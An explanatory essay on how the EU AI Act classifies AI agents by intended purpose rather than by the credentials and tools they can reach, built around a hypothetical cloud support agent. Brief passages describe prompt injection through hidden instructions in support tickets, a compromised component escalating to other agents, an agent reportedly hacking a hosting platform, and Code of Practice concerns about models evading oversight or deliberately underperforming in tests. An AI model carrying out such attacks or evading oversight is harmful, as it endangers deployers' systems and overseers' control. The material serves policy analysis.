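# Purpose-based AI risk tiers and what an agent can reach

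## AI agents, credentials and risk tiers

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, sorts AI systems into risk tiers based mainly on what their makers intend them to be used for. Software that ranks job applicants is therefore subject to strict requirements, while most office software is subject to few or none. AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps by calling tools with limited human supervision, fit this scheme less neatly. A company can buy an agent for routine clerical work and then connect it to the company's payment system or servers, and the agent can do damage through those connections regardless of its intended use. Export licensing officials and inspectors working under the Chemical Weapons Convention have long dealt with a similar difficulty, because some items with a harmless stated use can also be used to cause harm.

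### From model to agent

Every agent of this kind is built around a model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) proposes that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and an architecture (the design that fixes how those numbers combine), and that a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Recital 97 of the Act, reproduced in the European Union's *AI Act Documents*, makes nearly the same distinction, saying that a model becomes an AI system only once someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. For example, GPT, Claude and Gemini are families of models, and a chat service that runs on one of them is a system.

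The line between a system and an agent is less clear. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, applies four tests rather than choosing among the existing definitions. The product must do most of a task without continuous input from the user. It must break a high-level goal into steps, which in practice means making at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. It must be able to change things in its surroundings, beyond conversing, and it must cope with vague instructions and new tasks. The test about changing things matters most for regulation. A chatbot usually causes harm when a person acts on its output, for instance by running malicious code it wrote, whereas an agent can run the code itself. Nearly all of the 30 agents rely on those three model families, so much of the difference between agents must come from what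 developers and customers attach to the model.

They attach mostly tools, which are functions an agent can call to read or change something outside itself, such as by querying a database or making a payment. The model produces a request to use a tool, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to produce its next request. This loop runs until the task is done or someone stops it.

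Many tools work only with a credential, a password, key or token that makes another computer system accept the agent's requests. The credential has permissions attached, which are the operations that the other system's access rules let the agent carry out directly. A server that receives a restart request with a valid key will normally check whether the key permits a restart, but it cannot check whether the restart is a good idea or is related to the job the agent was bought to do.

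Security agencies therefore start from permissions when they judge how dangerous an agent is. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-wrote, warns that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce. One of its examples is a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The guidance is not binding, but it measures risk differently from the AI Act.

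### Providers and deployers

The European Commission's *Article 3*, a web copy of the Act's definitions, distinguishes the two main roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. One firm can be both, for example when it builds an agent for its own staff.

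An AI system's provider often uses a model made by another company. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that this split is a particular problem for agents. The model's maker has the technical expertise but cannot fully foresee risks that arise only once the model is built into a specific agent, with specific tools, and used in a specific setting. System providers and deployers know the setting better but depend on the maker for information about the model's limits.

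Under Article 3(12), a system's intended purpose is the use the provider specifies for it, including the context and conditions of use, in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The agent's credentials often come later, from the deployer, which owns the servers and accounts and can issue keys to them. A careful provider might list the permissions its agent should hold as a condition of use, but the definition does not require it to.

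### The tiers and when they apply

The top tier is banned outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The law permits the next tier, high-risk systems, under heavy regulation. Article 6 defines this tier through two annexes. Annex I covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, and Annex III lists sensitive areas of use, with exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring as typical cases. A further group of systems, including those that talk to people or generate content, has transparency duties. All other systems have no tier-based duties. General-purpose AI models, which can do many distinct tasks and be built into many systems, have separate rules that depend on their capabilities.

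The high-risk threshold matters more than the others because, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, most of the Act's substantive obligations apply only to high-risk systems. These include continuous risk management, human oversight, and an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A provider whose system falls just below the threshold avoids nearly all of these obligations.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

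| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties and most of the remaining provisions |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition, on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
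| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for the products in Annex I |

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. By the time of the update, they had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The amendment also exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the duties take effect for them, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. It is not obvious whether giving an old agent a new credential counts as a change of design.

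A provider breaks the ninth prohibition if generating such material is the system's intended purpose. A provider also breaks it if the system's design or capabilities make that result reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards against it are inadequate. EU lawmakers can evidently write rules that depend on more than a system's stated purpose.

### Where agents fall

The Act has no legal category for AI agents, and the European Commission's position is that it does not need one. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on the Commission's help site for the law, says that an agent will typically contain at least one general-purpose AI model and will usually have some form of interface, which makes the whole an AI system. The existing definitions are therefore "sufficient to cover AI agents", and the rules for systems and the rules for models both apply.

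The answer then covers the rules that matter most. The bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities may oblige developers to build safeguards into their agents. Transparency duties apply to agents meant to interact with people or generate content. An agent that counts as a high-risk system must also meet the requirements for that class, which the Commission describes as ensuring safety and trustworthiness "for its intended usage". Autonomy and tool use can be decisive when the Commission judges whether the underlying *model* poses a systemic risk, but the answer does not suggest that an agent's own tools or credentials would move the agent into a higher tier.

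Gardhouse and colleagues agree that most agents are AI systems under the Act, but add that they are not necessarily high-risk, since that depends partly on intended use. The European Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary at this stage" and has put the evaluation of agents' safety and security out to tender. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the AI Act Advisory Forum, which met on 16 November 2026, was still discussing agents as a possible subject for its advice.

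### One purpose, two agents

Suppose a cloud hosting company, which rents servers to other businesses, uses a support agent. The agent's stated purpose is handling trouble tickets, the messages customers send when something stops working. Version A can read the tickets and label them so that each reaches the right team. Version B can do the same, but also holds an administrator credential that can restart and delete customers' servers. A company could reasonably want version B because restarting a server fixes many outages, and the agent can do it at any hour.

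If version A misreads a ticket, an outage report goes to the billing queue and the customer waits longer than necessary, whereas version B may delete a server that a business was running on. Outsiders write the tickets, so an attacker can also hide instructions in one and hope the model follows them, which is known as prompt injection. A successful attack on version A produces a wrong label or perhaps exposes other people's tickets, while one on version B gives the attacker an administrator's control over other people's machines.

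The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors describe a similar hypothetical case. An organisation's agent triages support tickets and looks up account information. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another supplier and grants broad access at start-up without a proper review. An attacker compromises the component and, while the agent's purpose is still ticket triage, uses its standing permissions to call sensitive account functions and then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

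Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes a real product that also comes in two versions. The agent helps engineers keep cloud services running, and whoever sets it up chooses between two permission levels. At the "Reader" level, the agent can inspect resources and query logs, but it needs an administrator's authorisation before it restarts anything. At the "Privileged" level, it can carry out approved actions directly, such as restarting containers (packaged programs) or scaling resources. Microsoft recommends starting with Reader, the default, and moving up once the customer trusts the agent's behaviour, which takes one change in a settings menu. Customers can withdraw a whole group of resources from the agent, but they cannot remove individual permissions. The Reader level is not strictly read-only, since the agent can still close monitoring alerts and change monitoring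 settings.

The hosting company's paperwork for versions A and B can be identical, because both exist to handle trouble tickets. The Commission's examples of high-risk uses do not include that job, and on a first reading both versions fall in the same tier, with transparency duties at most. Yet version B is riskier under Article 3(2) of the Act, which defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. If each version misreads one ticket in a thousand, errors are equally likely, but the worst result is a delay with version A and a destroyed server with version B.

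The charge against purpose-based tiers is that an agent's tools and credentials regularly let it reach more than its stated purpose suggests, so the tiers tend to rate risk too low. One invented example cannot settle whether this is true. The high-risk tests may catch version B on a closer reading. Companies may also rarely give such credentials to agents with simple jobs, in which case version B is an exception that ordinary security practice can handle.

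## Intended purpose: how the EU AI Act decides which systems are high-risk

Before selling the ticket agent or putting it into service, the provider must decide under Article 6 of the AI Act whether it is a high-risk system. No public authority classifies the agent in advance, but national market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale, can challenge the provider's decision later.

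The most detailed account of how to do this is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but supervisors are likely to start from them. The public could comment until 23 July, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a summary on its help site for the Act. The Commission was still calling the guidelines a draft in late October 2026, so its readings could still change. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, an article by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, says the final version is planned for the end of the year.

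### Purpose and foreseeable misuse

Classification starts from the intended purpose, as the provider describes it under Article 3(12). The Commission wants that description to cover the system's functions and state its scope unambiguously. An honest provider of version B would therefore mention that the agent restarts servers.

Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. A plausible example is an engineer asking the ticket agent to clear out some old servers because it happens to have access.

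Misuse is by definition outside a system's intended purpose, so it normally does not affect the system's tier. Once a system is classed as high-risk, its provider must assess and manage the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of proper use. The provider of a system that is dangerous mainly when misused may therefore never have to assess the risks of misuse.

### The product route

Article 6 sets out two routes into the high-risk class, one for each annex. Under the product route, in Article 6(1), the AI system must be a product covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I, such as those on lifts, toys and medical devices, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, a check of its compliance by an outside body.

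A component is a safety component if it has a safety function, meaning the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger people or property, whatever the provider intended. The European Commission illustrates the difference with household gas appliances. An AI system that tunes combustion to save energy has no safety function, but it is a safety component if the appliance's design means a fault could produce carbon monoxide or a fire. A system that only schedules heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because its failure would leave the house cold or raise the bill.

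The failure test comes close to measuring what a system can do to the world, and the Commission notes that providers have less control over its result than over their own statement of purpose. But the test is of little use for office agents. Annex I is an exhaustive list of laws on products such as lifts, toys and medical devices, and it does not cover software that answers support tickets for a hosting company.

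### The Annex III route

Most agents that become high-risk will probably do so through Article 6(2), which refers to Annex III. The annex names eight areas and gives a closed list of uses for each.

| Area in Annex III | One of the listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Recognising emotions from biometric data, such as a voice |
| Critical infrastructure | Acting as a safety component in the supply of water or electricity |
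| Education and vocational training | Evaluating what students have learned |
| Employment and management of workers | Recruiting or selecting staff |
| Essential private and public services | Scoring a person's creditworthiness |
| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Assessing the risk posed by people who want to enter |
| Justice and democratic processes | Influencing the outcome of an election or referendum |

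A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if its intended purpose is one of the listed uses. For example, a system that scores people's creditworthiness is high-risk, but one that scores companies from their balance sheets is not. An accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering falls outside the law enforcement area because it is not acting for the police. The Commission can add uses only by adopting a further legal act under set conditions.

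Paragraph 70 of the European Commission's draft calls the match between a system's intended purpose and a listed use "the only relevant determinant" on this route. Under paragraph 77, a system whose intended purpose includes none of the listed uses cannot be high-risk under Annex III. The Commission also says that having a human in the loop does not lower the tier. A CV-ranking tool stays in the same tier even if a recruiter approves each result, and human oversight is one of the duties that follow from high-risk status.

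Version B's administrator credential is therefore irrelevant at this stage unless it changes what the agent is for.

### The exemption for minor tasks

A provider whose system does fall under a listed use can still take it out of the class through Article 6(3), which the Commission calls the filter. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories or finding duplicates.
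- It improves the result of work that a human has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews the matter.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing or searching files.

All four rest on the idea that the system does not materially influence a decision. A system that sorts school applications by the grade applied for can pass, but one that labels documents as more or less useful to the case officer probably cannot, because it has begun to assess the case. The filter is not available on the product route or to any system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate someone's character, behaviour or circumstances.

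Providers apply the filter to their own systems. They must write down their reasoning before a system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments simplified the registration but kept both duties. Authorities can ask for the assessment, overrule it, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

According to the European Commission, a system that meets one of the four conditions is exempt even if some risk remains, and nobody separately assesses whether it is dangerous. Suppose an agent only files visa documents into fixed folders. It could be exempt as a narrow procedural tool even if its login also allows it to delete the archive, because the four conditions don't cover that kind of access.

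### Broad products and linked agents

Many agents have no single purpose. Their makers sell them as assistants for almost any computer work, which may include screening job applicants. Under paragraph 12 of the draft, if the provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat the intended purpose as including those uses, and the system is high-risk. This applies particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given the system's functions and capabilities.

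A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough to keep a system out of the high-risk category. If the terms of a general office agent forbid its use for recruitment but the product video shows the agent ranking CVs, the video is evidence that recruitment is an intended purpose. Limits on use must be clear, concrete and consistent across the contract, the manual and the advertising.

In paragraph 12, the Commission considers what a system can do as well as what its maker says about it. However, the capabilities only help to show that a *listed* use is within the system's purpose. The rule may answer some of the critics' complaints about general assistants, but it does not change how a narrowly described ticket agent is classified, because capabilities do not create a new ground for high-risk status.

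Paragraph 75 blocks another way to avoid the high-risk class, which is to split a sensitive job among several modest-looking systems. For example, one agent could collect job applications, another could summarise them and a third could propose a shortlist. If the combined purpose or joint output of several AI systems materially influences a decision about an individual, the Commission treats them as one system, and no part can use the filter on its own. This expressly includes agentic systems that coordinate through linked actions, if those actions together serve "an intended high-risk purpose".

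The proviso limits which systems the rule can cover. If the ticket agent passes requests to a billing agent and a server-maintenance agent, the three together may be able to do far more damage than any one of them, but their combined purpose is still customer support, which Annex III does not list.

### When someone changes the purpose

Providers often lose control of their systems after the sale. Article 25(1) therefore transfers the provider's duties to another party, such as a distributor or deployer, in certain cases. This happens when that party puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards, or changes the intended purpose of a system that was *not* high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

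The last situation would arise if the hosting company bought version A to label tickets and later used it to rate the performance of its support staff. Evaluating workers is one of the listed employment uses, so the company would have given the system a high-risk purpose and would legally become its provider.

Now suppose the company keeps the purpose the same but gives version A the administrator credential, which turns it into version B. The rule on substantial modification does not apply, because it covers only systems that were already high-risk. The rule on changed purposes does not apply because the agent still handles tickets. Even if restarting servers counted as a new purpose, the agent would still not be high-risk, because Annex III does not list server maintenance. The new credential could therefore greatly change the damage the agent can do without triggering Article 25. The Commission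 is preparing separate guidelines on this article, which may cover such changes in more detail.

The 2026 amendments clarified the original provider's duties to the new provider. The original provider stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must cooperate with the new one, hand over the necessary documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one, so a cautious supplier of general office agents has good reason to include that restriction in its contracts.

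### What high-risk status triggers

Besides its duties on risk management, human oversight, accuracy and security, the provider of a high-risk system must meet quality standards for training data, write technical documentation and usable instructions, and build in automatic logging. The provider also needs a quality management system and a conformity assessment before sale, and must monitor the product and report serious incidents afterwards. Deployers' duties include following the instructions and assigning competent people to oversee the system.

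Several of these requirements would be useful for version B. Lawmakers aimed them partly at unpredictable model behaviour and vulnerability to attacks by third parties, the two most obvious reasons the ticket agent might delete the wrong server. Logs would help the company find out what happened, and the duty to consider foreseeable misuse would require someone to think about engineers borrowing the agent's access.

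Below the threshold the AI Act requires none of this, although other laws, such as those on data protection, continue to apply.

### The fire alarm and the ticket agent

The Annex III entry most likely to make Version B high-risk is the one on critical infrastructure, because a cloud hosting company may be part of a country's critical digital infrastructure. The entry covers AI systems that the provider intends as safety components in managing and operating that infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to Recital 55 of the Act, these systems are included because their failure could endanger life and health on a large scale and disrupt social and economic activity.

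The European Commission sets out the test in paragraphs 178 to 194 of its draft. A provider would go through it roughly as follows.

The first question is whether the system has a safety function. For critical infrastructure, the Commission interprets this to mean that the system must *directly* protect the infrastructure's physical integrity against events that would physically hurt people or damage property. It accepts six kinds of function, including detecting dangerous conditions, preventing or limiting harm, and supervising another safety system. Systems that only support, inform, organise or optimise do not qualify, nor do systems intended solely for cybersecurity or components designed only to prevent non-physical harm. The provider should also consider whether a backup system would prevent the damage.

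It would then check the sector. Cloud computing and data centre services are on the list of essential digital services, which also includes internet exchange points and domain name services.

Finally, the system counts only if the organisation using it is a critical entity, a status that member states assign under a separate EU directive on the resilience of essential services. A small hosting company may well lack that status, in which case neither version of the agent would count. This example assumes that the company has it.

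The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples from the draft, covers almost exactly this case. A system that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre is high-risk because it directly protects the building and the people in it. AI for "trouble tickets management" is not high-risk, because the Commission regards it as a way to improve service quality and operations.

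| Question | Fire alarm controller | Ticket agent, version A | Ticket agent, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is it for? | Controlling fire alarms | Sorting tickets | Resolving tickets, including by restarting servers |
| Does it directly protect the physical infrastructure? | Yes | No | No |
| Is it used in a listed sector? | Yes, cloud computing | Yes, cloud computing | Yes, cloud computing |
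| Is its user a critical entity? | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| Is it high-risk under the draft? | Yes | No | No |
| Can it delete customers' servers? | *Not asked* | *Not asked* | *Not asked* |

The test depends on the system's function, the kind of harm it guards against, the sector, the user's legal status and whether backups exist. It does not cover which credentials the system holds or which operations they permit. Versions A and B are the same on every factor that decides the result, and would be even if version B's provider fully disclosed the restart function.

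The Commission sometimes considers whether a system can act. A system that adjusts traffic lights in response to traffic is high-risk, while an analytics platform that studies the same traffic without directly triggering changes is not. Patrol robots in heating plants are also not high-risk, because they can detect problems but cannot intervene. In these examples, though, the ability to act matters because it helps to show that the system protects something. They give no reason to classify an agent as high-risk if it can act but has no protective function.

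The Commission's examples are not perfectly consistent. A real-time translation tool for public transport staff is high-risk, on the ground that good communication contributes to safety. A system that forecasts imbalances in the electricity grid is not high-risk, even though the Commission accepts that its errors could affect the grid's stability and disrupt the supply. The Commission's reason is that there is no direct link between the system and the potential harm. Someone judging by consequences would probably have classified the two systems the other way round.

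### The new definition of a safety component

Two months after the Commission published its draft, lawmakers changed the definition on which this test depends. The change is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the same amending law that postponed the high-risk duties. Under the new wording of Article 3(14), a component has a safety function only if its provider means it to protect people or property, by averting dangers or making them less serious. New paragraphs in Article 6 then add three clarifications:

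- Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.
- Article 6(1b) brings a system back in, despite that exclusion, if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.
- Article 6(1c) disregards outside conformity assessments that a product needs only because of other risks, such as radio interference.

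Lawmakers said the old definition was too unclear for providers to apply and might make too many systems high-risk. The amendment therefore ties the safety function more closely to the provider's intentions. It also puts the failure test in its own paragraph, which could matter for agents.

Suppose version B works for a hosting company that serves a hospital, and deleting the wrong server would cut doctors off from patient records. A lawyer could argue that Article 6(1b) makes the agent a safety component because its failure would endanger health, even though its purpose is service efficiency. Article 6(1a) applies "for the purposes of this Regulation", which suggests that its exception covers critical infrastructure as well as the product route. On that reading, the agent's access would matter indirectly, because without that access its failure could not be dangerous.

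The argument faces serious obstacles. Annex III covers only systems that the provider *intends* as safety components, and a provider is unlikely to intend a ticket agent as one. The Commission says in its draft that a system in critical infrastructure is a safety component only if it performs one of the six safety functions, so meeting the failure test alone would not be enough there. The ticket example and the grid forecast both support the same conclusion. But the draft predates the amendment, so the final guidelines may have to explain how the two fit together.

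Even if the argument succeeded, it would bring few agents into the high-risk class. In its discussion of products, the Commission does not count purely financial loss, reputational harm or minor disruption as endangerment. If version B deleted a retailer's online shop or an accountant's files, the loss could be ruinous without putting anyone in physical danger, and the agent would remain outside the class.

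The timing is also somewhat uncertain. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*, an entry in a tracker of digital legislation, lists the new paragraphs of Article 6 as applying from 2 August 2028, eight months after the duties for critical infrastructure begin. The gap may make little practical difference, because the amended definition in Article 3(14) also includes the failure test.

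### Why lawmakers classify by use

The results for version B can make the Act look careless, but there are good reasons for building the tiers around use.

One reason to classify AI systems by intended purpose is that harm to people's rights usually occurs when somebody uses a system on them. Software that compares two photographs of a face works in much the same way wherever it runs. At an airport gate, it can compare a traveller with their own passport picture, which the European Commission regards as simple verification and leaves outside the high-risk class. If the gate also checks the face against a criminal database, the system becomes high-risk. The traveller could now be falsely matched with a suspect, a danger that an engineer could not have discovered by examining the algorithm.

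The same reasoning explains why systems with very little power can be high-risk. An AI system that listens to callers' voices in a call centre and transfers angry customers to a human can only route calls, but it is high-risk because inferring emotions from people's voices intrudes on them. A tier system based only on what software can change in other computers would miss both this system and a CV-ranking tool that has read-only access but keeps a thousand people from getting an interview.

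Classification by use is also technology-neutral. Annex III covers software that selects job applicants whether it is a simple statistical model, a chatbot or an agent, and whether the customer buys it as a product or a remote service. The Commission proposed the law in 2021, before the present generation of agents existed, but its rule on recruitment applies to agents that screen applicants without any amendment to the list. Rules that depend on technical details, such as a type of credential, would probably become outdated sooner and might reward companies for choosing a different architecture.

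Classifying systems by purpose also lets companies predict their duties. A provider has to classify its system before it reaches the market, when it knows what it is selling but often doesn't know which accounts its customers will connect. If the tier depended on those connections, the same product could be high-risk for one customer and unregulated for another, and an administrator could change its tier by changing a setting. The provider would have to comply in advance with duties that a customer might trigger later. Purpose gives one answer that holds across all the member states. When the European Union narrowed the definition of a safety component, its stated aim was to let providers determine how the rules applied to them.

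Purpose-based tiers also limit the burden of regulation. Most AI systems pose no serious threat to anyone's health, safety or rights, and the high-risk requirements are expensive to meet. A short, closed list of high-risk uses exempts the thousands of companies that want an agent to format spreadsheets from those requirements. A crude rule based on credentials could cover nearly every system, because credentials are so common in business software.

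These arguments are strongest for harms that come from judging people, such as an unfair refusal of credit, because the danger lies almost entirely in the use. They are weaker for harms such as a deleted server, where the damage depends much more on what the agent could reach than on why the company bought it. Predictability is an advantage in both cases, but a predictable rule can still put a system in the wrong tier.

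### Similar laws elsewhere

Other legislatures have built their rules around use. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, regulates "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that may significantly affect human life, physical safety or basic rights in listed areas such as energy, health care, hiring and loan screening. Companies must check for themselves whether a system qualifies and can ask the responsible ministry to confirm. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. Colorado's AI law of 2024 covers systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about matters such as a person's job, housing, insurance or loan. Legislators later postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026 to give themselves time to revise it, so the 2024 text illustrates the approach but may not reflect the state's current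 rules. The 2024 definition depends on what a system does once deployed, so the maker's own description carries less weight than it does in the EU. Version B would probably still fall outside the definition, because restarting or deleting a company's server is not a decision about a person's job, loan or similar matter.

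## Capability: the Act's separate rules for powerful models

The AI Act considers what AI can do mainly in its rules for general-purpose AI models, which are separate from the tiers for systems. Those rules grade a model by its capability, meaning what it can do if given the means. Capability is different from intended purpose. It is also different from reach, which is everything an agent can read or change, directly or through other systems, with its tools and credentials. Giving an agent a password can greatly extend its reach without changing the model's capability.

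### A weak model with a password

Suppose one model is weak. It often misreads requests and cannot write a working program, but its owner, a hosting company, has given it an administrator password for every customer's server. A second model is strong enough to find unknown flaws in software and plan its work over several days, but it runs on a computer with no network connection, tools or credentials.

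Today the weak model is more dangerous than the strong one, which cannot reach anybody's server while it stays isolated. Deleting a server takes a single valid command, which the weak model can issue, and its poor understanding makes it more likely to pick the wrong server or follow an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a ticket.

The answer would reverse if somebody connected the strong model to the internet, because it could then gain access nobody had given it, for instance by exploiting a flaw or guessing a password. It would also reverse if someone took an attack program the model had written and ran it elsewhere. Isolation can also fail by accident, as it did shortly before *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that an OpenAI agent had hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. The strong model's worst case is also far worse,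 since the weak model can hardly damage anything beyond what its password opens. A model's reach limits the harm it can do now, but a capable model may be able to extend that reach.

### The compute threshold

Under the Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capability is hard to measure directly, so the Act uses training compute as a stand-in. It presumes systemic risk once a model's training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual additions and multiplications). The Act explains in *Recital 111* (the European Commission's web copy) that this total includes all computation meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. The total excludes the computation used to run the model after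 deployment.

According to *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal guide, a model's maker must notify the Commission within two weeks of discovering that a model meets the threshold, but it may challenge the presumption of systemic risk by arguing that the model's specific characteristics keep it from posing such a risk. The Commission may also change the threshold.

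The threshold for the systemic-risk class may need to change. The Georgetown University research centre CSET (2025) listed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models in that class, and newer models have since overtaken all four. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for these models suggested adding thresholds based on capability, in a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had assumed the strictest rules would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years.

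Compute measures an input to training, so a developer with a more efficient method can get the same capability with less compute. It also doesn't reflect what anyone later connects to the model.

### Tools and "reach" in Annex XIII

The Commission can also designate a model individually, even if its training stayed below the threshold. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists seven criteria for doing so. Points (a) to (d) cover the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. Points (e) to (g) cover its capabilities in tests, its effect on the EU market, and its number of registered end users.

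Point (e), which matters most for agents, requires the Commission to consider the model's level of autonomy and "the tools it has access to", along with benchmark results. The critics' charge therefore needs qualifying, because EU lawmakers did consider tool access, although they put it in the rules for models. The annex does not make clear which tools count. Tools supplied by the model's maker, such as web search or a place to run code, fit the wording easily. A customer's server-management console fits less well, because the Commission designates a model for the whole market while each customer connects different tools.

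Point (f) uses the word "reach" in a commercial sense. It concerns a model's high impact on the EU's internal market, which the Act presumes once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. A model that 10,000 such businesses use for proofreading would trigger that presumption, but a model with one customer would not, even if that customer let it operate a national power grid and so gave the agent a very large reach in the technical sense.

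The two versions of the ticket agent show the limits of this approach. Version A, which only labels tickets, and version B, which can delete servers, may well run on the same model. If so, they share one classification, and any duties that follow from it fall on the model's maker, not on the hosting company that issued the password.

### What the Code of Practice requires

The main duties of companies that make systemic-risk models are to evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act states these duties in general terms, and the Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, gives the details. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. CSET expected regulators to treat a company that follows the Code as complying with the Act, which is a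 strong incentive to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, while Meta refused.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies to models only, as one of its opening recitals states. The same recital nevertheless commits signatories to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the other software into which someone may build the model. Two appendices then list possible sources of risk. Appendix 1.3.1 has 14 capabilities, from offensive hacking to self-replication. Appendix 1.3.3 has 13 "affordances and other systemic risk sources", which concern a model's configuration and surroundings. These are the entries closest to the subject of agents:

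| Appendix | Item | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3.1 | 5 | "capabilities to operate autonomously" |
| 1.3.1 | 7 | "capabilities of long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising" |
| 1.3.1 | 9 | "capabilities to evade human oversight" |
| 1.3.1 | 13 | "capabilities to use tools, including 'computer use'" |
| 1.3.1 | 14 | "capabilities to control physical systems" |
| 1.3.3 | 1 | "access to tools (including other AI models/systems)", to computing power, or to physical systems such as critical infrastructure |
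| 1.3.3 | 4 | "level of human oversight (e.g. degree of model autonomy)" |
| 1.3.3 | 12 | "interactions with other AI models and/or AI systems" |

The Code puts the ability to *use* tools in the first list and *access* to tools in the second. A model that can operate a web browser has the capability whether or not anyone gives it a browser. This is nearly the distinction between capability and reach, and the Code treats both as reasons for concern.

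Appendix 3.2 turns this into a testing requirement. Signatories must try to bring out everything a model can do, and must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. At a minimum, they must match the skill of the attackers they are worried about. They must also match the model's expected context of use, with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". Scaffolding is the software around a model that runs its loop of tool calls. Two sources of information determine what counts as expected:

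- integrations into AI systems that are "planned or considered for the model";
- integrations "currently used for similar models", if the signatory knows of them and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model.

For example, a maker that knows its customers connect the current model to cloud servers should test the next one with similar controls.

Testing continues after launch. Under Measure 7.6, signatories must update their report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for the model's safety no longer holds. The measure lists new tools and major changes in how AI systems use the model as examples of such grounds. If a signatory adds the tools itself, it must finish the new risk assessment before releasing the result.

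These rules address tools more than the high-risk tiers do, but their aim is narrower. The Code covers systemic risks, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Every signatory has to assess four of them: loss of control, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents. A ticket agent that deletes one retailer's server is unlikely to come close to that level. Signatories must report serious harm to property within 15 days of learning that their model was involved. This requirement might cover the retailer's loss, but it applies only after the server has been deleted.

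### Credentials the model's maker never sees

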